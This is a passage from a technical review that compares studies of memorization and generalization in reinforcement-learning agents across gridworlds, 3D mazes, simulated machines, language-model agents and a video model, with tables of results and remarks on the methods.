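A memory that lasts for one episode would help only a little, because each level has one object of each kind and the agent learns an object's value by using it up. The generator rescales rewards according to how many objects are good, so the size of the first reward would give some information about that number, but the agent would have to risk using a bad object to get it. To do well from the start in a level with arbitrary rewards, the agent would need an image that also showed each object's value.

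## The same test in other mazes and simulators

The main evidence for memorization so far comes from a single study, whose agents saw the whole maze and trained with A3C. Four other studies from 2017 and 2018 also trained agents on a limited set of levels or starting conditions and tested them on others. Their agents saw anything from a complete grid to a first-person camera image, and some had to remember where they had been. Agents in all four studies did badly under at least some new conditions, but memorization is only one possible cause.

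### A lava world with one training level

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments that illustrate problems in AI safety. In one, the lava world, the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava. In DeepMind's published code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the grid has five rows of seven cells. In the training level, three lava cells block the middle of the top row and three more block the middle of the bottom row, leaving a bridge three rows wide. During testing, the program randomly moves this bridge up or down by one cell.

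The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for stepping into lava, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The shortest safe route in training goes one cell down, six to the right and one up, for a return of 50 − 8 = 42. When the bridge moves down, the best route takes ten steps and returns 40. When it moves up, the top row is clear and the agent can go straight to the goal for a return of 44.

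The middle row is safe in all three layouts. According to a comment in the code, agents were meant to learn this cautious route. But it takes ten steps in the training level, so an agent that follows it gives up 2 points there.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a version of A3C whose workers update the network at the same time, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. They ran each agent 20 times for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. On the shifted layouts, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5.

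These returns are too low for agents that simply repeated a memorized route. Suppose a program ignored the grid and always repeated the shortest training route. It would reach the goal whenever the bridge moved up, for a return of 42. When the bridge moved down, it would enter the lava on its third step, for −53. Its average would be

(42 − 53) / 2 = −5.5

Both agents did much worse than this. Walking straight into the lava loses little more than 50 points, so it cannot explain their averages either. In many episodes the agents must have wandered or got stuck until they had lost far more. Leike and colleagues report that agents either ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

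The networks probably failed because they had not learned how to respond to the inputs from the new grids. Both agents used a small MLP that received one number for each cell. The second row never contained lava in training, so the networks could not learn its effect there. Removing the lava from the top row made the task easier but also changed the input.

The lava world tests the agent under a distribution shift, whereas other tests use new levels from the same generator. Leike and colleagues note that the agent does not train on many variants of the lava, which would have made the test much less demanding. An agent cannot learn from a single level how the lava can move. The result shows how fragile a policy learned from one level can be, but not how many levels would make it reliable. Later experiments studied that question with five-by-five lava gridworlds. In *Specifying AI safety problems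 in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) called the poor results unsurprising because the agents were not designed to solve such problems. The test remains available as the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift*, which has two slightly different lava layouts so that researchers can train an agent on one and test it on the other.

### Language models in the lava world

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) repeated the tests with language models. The models received the grid as text, with letters for the agent, the lava and the goal. The instructions listed the four possible moves but did not mention the goal, the rewards or the danger. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and then chose a move. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps.

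Four models played without any training on the task. The table gives their average returns over 100 episodes. The best possible return is about 40. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every success returned 40 and every failure −55, as in two episodes that Çağatan and Zhao describe.

| Model | Average return | Estimated share of episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.67 | almost none |
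| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.93 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.12 | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.54 | 51% |

The models had no training level to memorize, so these failures are not memorization in the sense of the maze experiments. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini walked below the lava and turned upward too early because it had miscounted the columns and placed itself under the gap to the right of the lava. Çağatan and Zhao attribute such errors to unreliable tracking of positions in the text grid. All four models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better.

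The models in this evaluation were probably playing the original training layout rather than a shifted one, since DeepMind's code uses the training layout unless the experimenter switches to test mode. Two smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao also tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, averaged exactly −52.00 in each of five sets of ten episodes. With DeepMind's layouts and rewards, this is the return for walking right twice into lava in the top row. But one of the two shifted layouts has no lava in the top row, and a random choice between them would have produced that layout in about half of the episodes. In another example, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth briefly and still reached the goal in ten steps. The training layout leaves room for such a detour, but ten steps is already the minimum when the bridge moves down.

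Çağatan and Zhao then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts from the same start and makes the better ones more likely. Before training, the four models had average returns between −52 and −60. Returns rose steadily during training, and validation returns followed closely. The researchers call this the clearest success among the four environments they trained on, but they do not say which layouts they used for validation. If these were the same as in training, the result shows only that the models learned to solve that level, as A2C and Rainbow could also have done. Repeating the original test would require training the models on the first layout and validating them on the two shifted ones.

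### Finding the way back in first-person mazes

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), the agent moves through a three-dimensional maze and sees only what is in front of it. Its network has a recurrent memory and receives the previous action and reward. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and returns the agent to a starting position in the same maze, while the goal stays where it is. The agent has 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as possible. A good agent explores until it finds the goal, remembers the goal's location, and takes a short route back.

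Remembering a new maze for the length of one episode differs from memorization, because the agent can use that skill in any maze.

Dhiman and colleagues used two measures to find out whether agents made use of what they had seen. The first compares the time needed to find the goal initially with the average time needed to find it again:

Latency ratio = (N − 1)τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

where N is the number of times the agent reaches the goal, τ₁ the step at which it first does so and τ_N the step at which it last does so. If an agent reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600, the ratio is 3 × 300 / 300 = 3. An agent that searches from scratch every time has a ratio of about 1. The second measure, distance inefficiency, divides the distance the agent travels after first finding the goal by the approximate shortest distance. An agent that walks 30 cells where 20 would do has a value of 1.5.

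In the simplest experiments, an agent was trained and tested on a single maze with a fixed goal. Its distance inefficiency was close to 1, so it took nearly the shortest route. The latency ratio is not very informative here, because the agent has already learned the goal's location in training. When the goal moved between episodes but the maze stayed the same, the average latency ratio was above 1, meaning that the agents found the goal faster after the first time, though not by the shortest route.

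For the hardest experiments, Dhiman and colleagues generated 1,100 random mazes, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them, and tested the agents on the remaining 100. The average reward on the test mazes rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but did not rise significantly further at 500 or 1,000. Neither measure showed any sign that the agents used what they had seen earlier in the episode.

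The researchers also took agents trained on 1,000 mazes and tested them in two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. In both, the rate at which the agents chose the shorter route was indistinguishable from chance. In the first maze, a square loop, they took the shorter route 50.4% of the time and tended to keep going in the direction they faced at the start. The second maze had a junction where the initial direction did not matter, and there they chose the shorter route 42.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points.

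Dhiman and colleagues concluded that the agents' ability to use map information did not transfer to new mazes. But the agents trained on 1,000 mazes did not show this ability on their training mazes either. In tests on ten of those mazes, their latency ratio was again close to 1 and their distance inefficiency was large. The agents that did use map information had each trained on one maze, and the study did not test them on any other.

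The study is therefore weak evidence of memorization, because these agents never learned the required skill on a large set of mazes. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agents learned a general way of exploring, for which 100 mazes provided enough variety. This would also explain why the gains stopped so early, since 100 mazes may be enough to learn to explore efficiently but too few to learn to remember a route. Limited network memory or too little training could also have kept the agents from learning more.

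### Random mazes with a limited view

The RandomMazes experiment by Cobbe and colleagues in December 2018 provides clearer evidence, because the agents did well on their training levels. The mazes are squares with sides of 3 to 25 cells, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal within 500 steps. With its nine-by-nine view, the agent can see all of a five-by-five maze from any position. In the largest mazes, it sees at most 81 of 625 cells, or 13%, so it has to remember which passages it has tried. Its network combines a deep ConvNet with a recurrent memory.

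The agents trained for 256 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method related to A3C that limits how much the policy changes in each round of updates. The scores below are averages over three runs and correspond to the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.1 |
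| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

Cobbe and colleagues still measured a sizeable gap at 20,000 levels, but it almost disappears at 64,000. In the empty room of the earlier maze study, 1,000 levels were enough to nearly close the gap there.

The test scores may be a little too favourable. A three-by-three maze has few possible layouts, so some of the smallest test mazes probably match training mazes. The gap for mazes not seen in training would then be somewhat larger than the table shows, especially for the bigger training sets, which cover more of the small layouts.

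The training score rises from 92.1 with 1,000 mazes to about 99 with 16,000 or more. If the agents had relied entirely on memorizing mazes, a larger set should have been harder to master. Cobbe and colleagues found a similar pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of their platform game with several coins to collect. They attribute it to the range of difficulty in a large set, because skills that agents learn on easy levels help them with hard ones. The mazes also range from tiny to large, so the same explanation may apply.

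The rows also differ in how often an agent repeats each level. Since an episode lasts at most 500 steps, 256 million steps make up at least 512,000 episodes. An agent with 1,000 levels therefore plays each one more than 500 times on average. An agent with 128,000 levels may play each as few as four times on average, depending on how quickly it solves them, so it has much less opportunity to memorize any one maze.

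The researchers considered the need for memory a separate challenge for generalization. Their agents came close to the best possible policy with enough levels and training, but the researchers wondered whether another kind of recurrent network would generalize better from fewer mazes. They also tried lower-resolution or otherwise smaller inputs and found similar overfitting.

CoinRun-Platforms suggests that the need for memory alone does not explain why so many levels are needed to close the gap between training and test scores. Its agents used the same kind of recurrent network and had to explore, but with 6,400 levels they already scored 11.7 points in training and 11.4 in testing. The comparison is imperfect because a nearly optimal agent averages about 20 points, so these agents were still far from mastering their training levels, which can also keep the gap small.

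### How many seeds a simulated machine needs

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, who had tested agents with randomized rewards in simulated machines, also trained agents with ordinary rewards on different numbers of seeds. A few seeds were enough in most of these tasks.

In Acrobot, two connected rods hang from a fixed point. The agent can apply force only at the joint between them and has to swing the free end above a certain height. The seed determines the starting position and speeds. With very few training seeds, agents did worse on the 100 test seeds than on the training seeds, but this difference largely disappeared with about ten training seeds. That number was similar whether the agent received six numbers describing the rods or a series of screen images.

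In Thrower, the ball-throwing task, the seed determines the position of the target box. The table shows average returns on the 100 test seeds; values closer to zero are better. The last two columns show results for test episodes with initial states multiplied by 20 or 100, a shifted test like the one in the lava world.

| Training seeds | Ordinary initial states | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 100 |
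|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Training on five seeds produced most of the improvement, and raising the number to 100 added only about three points. Agents trained on five or more seeds also performed well when the initial states were 20 times as large. But when the researchers added strong noise to the agents' observations, even agents trained on 100 seeds fell to −93.7, almost as low as agents trained on a single seed without noise.

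Two other tasks showed no overfitting in their basic versions: Cartpole with its usual input of four numbers, and Reacher, in which a two-part arm moves its tip to a target. Cartpole agents that received screen images instead clearly overfitted. Even those trained on 100 seeds kept the pole up for only about 22 steps in new episodes, compared with 122 for agents that received the four numbers. Since more seeds did not help, the agents given images may have had trouble learning to balance the pole from images, in addition to any memorization.

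Training the network to also predict the next state and reward produced a gap in Reacher and widened the one in Thrower. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau suggest that learning a model of the environment from a few seeds compounds the bias in that limited data.

ThrowerMulti was created to test whether harder tasks need more training seeds. The agent must throw a ball into the correct one of five randomly placed boxes, which is identified by a number in the input. Throwing it into any other box earns no reward. Agents now overfitted even with 100 training seeds. With a single seed, performance on the test seeds improved slightly at first and then declined with further training, a pattern that had been rare in the gridworld mazes.

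An agent trained on one seed always starts from the same state, but it can still visit a great many states, because different actions lead to different movements. This may explain why so few seeds were enough in the simpler tasks. The laws of motion are the same for every seed, so an agent that tries many movements from one starting point learns much that is useful from another. Nearby targets in Thrower also need similar throws, and a network can interpolate between a few examples. In a maze, by contrast, moving one wall by a single cell can reverse the correct direction.

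### What agents see and what they have to remember

The table compares the environments by what the agent could see, what it had to remember during an episode, and how many training levels or seeds it needed before the gap became small.

| Environment | What the agent sees | What it has to remember | Training levels or seeds for a small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC, the empty room | Whole maze | Nothing | About 1,000 |
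| TUNNEL, the maze with corridors | Whole maze | Nothing | More than 1,000 |
| Lava world | Whole grid | Nothing | Unknown, only one training level |
| First-person mazes | View ahead | Goal and route | Unknown, agents did not master the training mazes |
| RandomMazes | Nine-by-nine patch | Explored passages | About 64,000 |
| Acrobot | Positions and speeds, or images | Nothing | About 10 |
| Thrower | Positions and speeds | Nothing | About 5 |
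| ThrowerMulti | Positions, speeds and the correct box | Nothing | More than 100 |

The agents with a full view and no need for memory required from five to more than 1,000 levels. The number seems to depend a good deal on how much the levels vary. Thrower levels differ mainly in the position of one box. A BASIC level has five objects and a starting position, and TUNNEL adds a new set of walls. The change from Thrower to ThrowerMulti supports this explanation best, because it kept the same arm and training method but made the task more varied by adding boxes and a choice between them.

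RandomMazes needed the most levels. Its agents had a limited view and needed memory, but its mazes were also up to 25 cells wide, compared with 13 for TUNNEL, and it used a different network and training method. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show how much of the difference in levels comes from the limited view.

The hidden-image experiment by Zhang, Ballas and Pineau comes closer to isolating this effect. Even with 10,000 training images and correct labels, the agent that uncovered each image piece by piece did worse on new images than on familiar ones, and the gap was larger than for a comparison model that received the whole image before answering. The researchers attribute this to the many partly uncovered versions that one image can produce, which give the agent more varied inputs. The same should be true of a maze that an agent explores in different orders.

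A limited view could also have the opposite effect, because it gives the agent less information for recognizing a level. A three-by-three view has at most 2⁸ = 256 wall patterns, since each of the eight cells around the agent is either wall or free. Many mazes share the same patterns, so an agent without memory could not learn a separate route for each maze. A nine-by-nine patch shows far more detail and may often be enough to identify a familiar maze.

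*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) provides some support for this idea. It used Karel, a gridworld in which the agent can receive either the entire grid or only the cells around it. With the narrow view, the agent's surroundings on a staircase can look identical on the way up and on the way down, so a fully connected network cannot choose correctly in both cases without some record of what happened before. Even so, agents with the narrow view and a simpler model could generalize from small training grids to grids of 100 by 100 cells.

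Newer environments make it easier to separate these effects. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) offers three mazes in two versions, one showing the agent only the two-by-three block of cells in front of it and the other showing the whole maze. However, the layouts are fixed, and only the start and goal change. Memory Maze 2D, described in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generates random mazes of 9 by 9 to 15 by 15 cells with a three-by-three view. Researchers could train agents on pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 such mazes, once with the narrow view and once with the full one, to measure whether hiding most of a maze makes memorization more or less likely.

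## Dropout, ensembles and more varied training levels

Agents that Leike and colleagues trained on a single lava level failed when the lava moved. Training on more levels is an obvious remedy, and researchers have also tried changing how the network learns and how the agent chooses its actions. A remedy can raise scores on new levels without reducing how much the agent memorizes about the training levels, if it makes the agent better at finding its way in general.

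### Nine networks and a blocker

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on random five-by-five gridworlds, each with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering lava, and either ends the episode. If neither happens within 50 steps, it earns 0. In the Full version, the agent sees the whole grid. In the Reveal version, it has a three-by-three view and uncovers the map as it moves, so it may have to search for the goal. Training and test levels come from the same generator, unlike in the earlier lava world, where the test layouts were shifted.

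The basic agent was a DQN with a small MLP, trained for a million episodes on between 1 and 1,000 levels. When trained on 1,000 levels, it played them almost perfectly but still sometimes entered lava on new ones.

Kenton and colleagues published their results only as curves. For new levels in Reveal, the axis is marked from 0 to 9% for episodes that end in lava and from 25% to 75% for solved levels. In the appendix, which covers more methods and both versions, the lava axis is marked up to 12%. Seeing the whole map helped agents solve more new levels in Full than in Reveal, but they entered lava about equally often in both.

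The grid is so small that 1,000 levels cover many of the possible layouts. If all 25 cells are free, there are 25 × 24 = 600 ways to place the lava and the goal, and 1,000 random levels contain about 81% of them. Most new levels would then differ from some training level only in the agent's starting cell, if at all. The remaining failures may come from unfamiliar layouts, or from starting cells far from any route the agent had learned.

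The researchers tried several changes to the DQN, including dropout, which switched off 20% of the units at random, and an ensemble of nine DQNs trained separately from different initial weights. The ensemble chose each action either by averaging the nine estimates of each action's return and taking the highest, or by a vote among the networks.

They also trained a second network, a classifier called a blocker, to predict whether an action would lead into lava. Its training data were all the states and actions from the DQN's training, labeled by whether the action led into lava. In a test level, the blocker checks the DQN's preferred action and rejects it if the predicted probability of lava is above a threshold. It then checks the next-best action, and so on. If it rejects every action, the episode ends.

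With most of these methods, the agent entered lava less often on new levels than the plain DQN did. In one example from Full, a step to the left would have taken the agent into lava. One of the nine networks rated that step highest, but the average of all nine did not, and the blocker also rejected it.

Averaging and voting work best when the networks make different mistakes. If each of the nine networks independently chose lava in 10% of dangerous situations, a majority would choose it in only about 0.09% of them. But the nine networks trained on the same levels, so they probably shared many mistakes. This may be why the ensemble reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them.

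An ensemble does not change what any single network has memorized. All nine networks may depend on details of their training levels, but their average can still do better than one network where those details suggest different actions. The ensemble and the blocker therefore both improved test results by changing the decision rule. Dropout acts on the network during training, so it could have reduced memorization, but fewer deaths on new levels are not enough to show that it did.

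### Fewer deaths and fewer goals

With more than 100 training levels, the DQN with a blocker entered lava less often than the plain DQN but solved fewer new levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker rejected some safe actions.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for entering lava. In an invented example, a plain agent solves 75% of new levels and enters lava in 6%, while an agent with a blocker solves 65% and enters lava in 2%. With a 1-point penalty for lava, their average returns are 0.69 and 0.63, so the plain agent seems better. With a penalty above 2.5 points, the agent with the blocker would have the higher return. Kenton and colleagues reported the two rates separately because they considered running out of time an acceptable failure and entering lava an unacceptable one.

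A later version of the paper, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), also tested similar methods in the platform game CoinRun, where they did not significantly reduce catastrophes. This may be partly because a blocker recognizes only actions that lead to disaster immediately. In a platform game, the mistake may be to jump, and the danger may become obvious only once the character is in the air. Disagreement among the ensemble's networks still helped predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps, so it could serve as a warning for a person to take over.

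### Selective noise and an information bottleneck

Dropout adds noise to a network. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) argue that this noise causes problems in reinforcement learning that do not arise in image classification. A noisy policy can take a bad action that ends the episode early, so the agent collects worse data. Noise in the critic makes its estimates of future return less reliable.

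A third problem arises in PPO, which uses the same experience for several updates. It divides an action's current probability by its probability when the agent took it. Dropout can change this ratio even if no weight has changed, because it switches off different units during the update. For example, an action's probability might fall from 0.5 to 0.25, giving a ratio of 0.5.

Selective noise injection turns the noise off when the agent acts and when the critic estimates a value. The update to the policy is a mixture,

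G = λ · G(without noise) + (1 − λ) · G(with noise)

where G is the direction in which the weights change and λ is between 0 and 1. Only the second term includes noise, and only in the policy that is being updated. The network still has to learn to work with noise, but the noise no longer spoils its data.

Igl and colleagues combined this with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the network can pass on about the current state. An encoder turns the state s into a probability distribution over a set of numbers z. The policy receives a sample of z and chooses an action from it. For an action a with advantage A, the part of the loss that concerns the policy is

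−A · log q(a | z) + β · KL( p(z | s) ‖ q(z) )

where q(a | z) is the probability of the action and p(z | s) is the encoder's distribution. The reference distribution q(z) is the same for every state, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

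If z is a single number and the encoder always produces the reference distribution, the penalty is zero, but z contains no information about the state. If the encoder instead produces a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for some state, the divergence is about 3.8. Because keeping information about the state increases the penalty, the network should keep it only where it improves the choice of action. A detail that helps in one training level is penalized as much as a feature that helps in all of them, so it is less likely to be worth keeping.

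A supervised experiment in the same paper supports this reasoning. Each artificial training example encoded its class in two ways, only one of which stayed the same in the test data. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, so their test performance showed which encoding they relied on. The bottleneck was better than the other methods at finding the encoding that generalized, especially with few examples. This is evidence that it can reduce memorization, at least in a classifier.

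In the maze experiment, Multiroom, the agent sees a complete gridworld of one, two or three rooms in a row and has to open the doors between them to reach a goal. The generator makes a new random layout for every episode, so there are no separate training and test levels. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. The fully trained agents without a bottleneck all solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts.

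Layouts almost never recur in Multiroom, so the experiment does not test the finite-level setting. Igl and colleagues attribute the improvement to more general features, which an agent needs in order to learn from states it rarely sees twice. Less noisy exploration probably also helped, because removing noise from the agent's actions improved its results on layouts with several rooms but slightly lowered them on single rooms.

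The same researchers also trained agents on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, starting from a baseline that already used weight decay and altered images. Adding the bottleneck with selective noise significantly improved performance on new levels. Performance fell when they instead added ordinary dropout or batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activity using statistics from each batch. This is better evidence that the bottleneck helps when training levels are limited, although CoinRun is a platform game rather than a maze.

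*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports gains in a maze and several simulated machines from an information bottleneck whose penalty increases gradually during training. The weak initial penalty lets the policy learn something useful before its information is tightly restricted. The paper concludes that preventing memorization of the training observations improves generalization. Higher scores under new conditions are consistent with this, but directly measuring what the network had retained about its training levels would provide stronger evidence.

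### Measuring whether an agent recognizes a level

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) used such a measure in *DRED*. They trained agents on 200 levels of each ProcGen game, then trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the activity in the last layer that the actor and critic share. When every level was equally likely to come up in the agents' training, the classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

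Prioritized level replay lowered this figure to 35%. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes this method as choosing levels by their potential for further learning. The method usually estimates this potential from the critic's error, the average difference between the return the critic predicted and the return the agent obtained. It chooses levels with large errors more often. A smaller share of its choices goes to levels the agent has not played recently, because their estimates may be out of date.

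Garcin and colleagues explain why this can reduce memorization. Suppose two levels look identical at the start, but the goal is five steps away in one and 20 in the other. A critic that does not recognize the levels can only predict the average return, so it is wrong in both. Once it learns to recognize them, it can predict both returns correctly. Replay then samples these levels less often, so the agent trains less on levels it has learned to recognize.

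They connect recognition to the generalization gap through a theorem by Bertrán and colleagues:

Gap ≤ √( 2D² · I / n )

Here n is the number of training levels, D is the width of the range of possible returns, and I is the information that the agent's policy contains about which level it is in. If an agent perfectly recognizes ten equally common levels, I is ln 10 (about 2.3) and the limit is 0.68D. With 10,000 such levels, perfect recognition raises I to 9.2, but the limit falls to 0.04D. More levels therefore lower the limit even for an agent that recognizes all of them.

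Across games and ways of choosing levels, more information about the level correlated with a larger gap between training and test scores (0.6). When the researchers chose levels to be hard to recognize, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest. But these agents also learned less during training and had the lowest test scores.

Of the remedies, replay by critic error has the most direct evidence of reduced memorization, since level recognition fell while test scores improved on average. That evidence is still indirect for mazes. Even an agent that can solve mazes in general needs to represent where the walls and objects are, and a classifier could use that information to identify a level. Recognition is harmful only if the agent uses it to choose actions that do not suit other levels.

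### Generating, replaying and editing mazes

An experimenter who has the level generator can avoid a fixed training set by making a new random level for each episode, as Mnih and colleagues did in Labyrinth. But the agent learns nothing from many random levels because they are too easy or too hard for it.

Methods for unsupervised environment design try to choose more useful levels automatically. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes two ways to score a level. One is regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, researchers estimate regret from the agent's own results. The other score is learnability,

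p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. It is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

One version of replay draws new levels from a random generator, keeps those with high estimated regret, and trains the agent only on these. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) tested agents on tasks such as reaching a certain object in hand-designed mazes they had not trained on. When the object was a blue ball in a nine-room maze, agents trained on random levels succeeded 0% of the time, and agents trained with replay succeeded 20% of the time (95% confidence interval 6% to 38%). Both groups succeeded 0% of the time when the object was a blue key or a blue square in the same maze.

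The best-known level-editing method, ACCEL, makes small random changes to levels with high regret and keeps the results that still have high regret, so simple levels can gradually become complicated. *TRACED* (2025) tested it on PerfectMazeLarge, a maze environment kept out of training, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 20% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 25 points over ten runs. The paper's own method, TRACED, also estimates how much practice on one level helps with others. It reached 27%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, after half as many updates. Random generation and replay did far worse. The deviations are too large to be sure whether TRACED is better than ACCEL.

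The differences were much clearer in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), which tested agents on hand-designed Sokoban levels. Here are the average success rates on four of them:

| Sokoban level | Random generation | Choice by learnability | Replay | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 46% | 83% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
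| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents trained on an unlimited supply of random levels solved none of these four. They had no fixed set to memorize, so they probably failed because they lacked useful practice. The weak results for learnability are surprising, because *Dreaming in Code* cites work in which this score often did better than estimated regret. Which score works best seems to depend on the environment.

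Replaying and editing newly generated levels therefore raised test scores mainly by giving the agent better practice. These results do not show how to get more from a small fixed set of levels, and the methods can fail when the new levels follow the wrong rules. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, gave agents 512 gridworld levels in which moss tiles tended to be near the goal and lava tiles far from it. The agents could see only nearby cells, so their best strategy was to follow the moss.

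Random generation, replay with random generation, and editing all produced many levels without this pattern. Agents trained with these methods had a small generalization gap, but only because they did poorly on both the 512 original levels and 200 new ones of the same kind. Garcin and colleagues got better results with a neural network that learned to produce levels resembling the original 512. Agents that also trained on these levels earned 1.25 times the return of the next-best method on new levels. Of these methods, this one comes closest to fixing the original maze problem because it extends a finite set of levels without replacing the set's rules.

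### Training with several map generators

A generator can produce any number of different levels that still have much in common. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with four generators. One scatters obstacles in an open space, one makes mazes, one makes irregular passages, and one assembles tiles into layouts such as caverns and warehouses. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner and knows the direction and distance of its goal. The researchers trained each policy with one generator or all four, then tested it on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs.

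| Training maps | Open space | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The policy trained in open space drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of the mazes. It could fail this way without memorizing individual maps, because driving straight at the goal works on almost any map from the first generator. The policy would have scored nearly perfectly on new maps from that generator.

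Individual maps were also hard to memorize because the program replaced them every million steps during the 100 million steps of training. With 4,096 simulations running at once, each ran for only about 244 steps before the maps changed, less than half of the longest possible episode. The study therefore avoids the finite-level setting, and its result concerns the range of situations covered in training.

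Jestel and colleagues call generator diversity the most important factor for generalization, which fairly describes the average over all four kinds of map. On mazes alone, however, training with all four generators raised success only from 75.1% to 76.7%. Most of the remaining failures were timeouts, as the robot learned to avoid walls but often failed to find a way around them.

Route information helped much more. In a second experiment, also with all four generators, the researchers found a path with the A* search algorithm and gave the policy directions to the next five points on it. Success on mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. A policy with recurrent memory but no directions reached 81.0%. Because A* solved the maze, the network only had to follow the path at a safe speed. This system needs a map in advance, unlike the planning networks, which learn to compute a route.

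### Reinforcement learning for a video model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned to generate videos. The model receives a picture of a maze and produces a video of an object moving through it. A tracking program extracts the object's path and compares it with the best route. The reward is

R = 0.3 · E + 0.5 · P + 0.2 · F

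where E is 1 if the whole path matches and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of the route completed before the first wrong step. F measures whether the maze itself stays unchanged, since a video model could otherwise make a wall disappear. Training used a version of GRPO, the method from the lava-world experiment with language models, and compared eight videos for each maze.

Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on videos of correct solutions. Without this training, the original model produced almost no correct paths, and reinforcement learning gave poor results. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning.

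| Maze type | Exact best route: before | Exact best route: after | Reached goal: before | Reached goal: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular paths | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Three-dimensional | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Traps to avoid | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

The model reached the goal about as often as before, but it followed the exact best route much more often in four of the five maze types. It did worse on irregular mazes.

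Liu and colleagues suspect that training on example solutions encourages memorization, and that reinforcement learning leads to more general strategies. Their strongest evidence comes from models that they describe as trained only on easy mazes. On hard regular mazes, the model trained on examples never produced the exact route, compared with 29.2% after reinforcement learning. On hard irregular mazes, the model trained on examples did better, with 54.2% compared with 20.8% after reinforcement learning. The average after reinforcement learning over easy, medium and hard regular mazes is 61.1%, exactly the score in the main comparison. This may therefore be the same model as the main one, in which case the two models compared here may not have trained on the same mazes.

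Results in new visual styles were also mixed. In one new style, reinforcement learning raised the share of exact routes on regular mazes from 1.4% to 31.9%, but lowered it on trap mazes from 9.7% to zero. A model that had learned only the structure of the maze should have handled new colours and textures on both types of maze. Reinforcement learning raised many test scores, but showing that it reduced memorization would also require comparing scores on the training mazes for the models with and without it.

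## Why training reward does not favour the general policy

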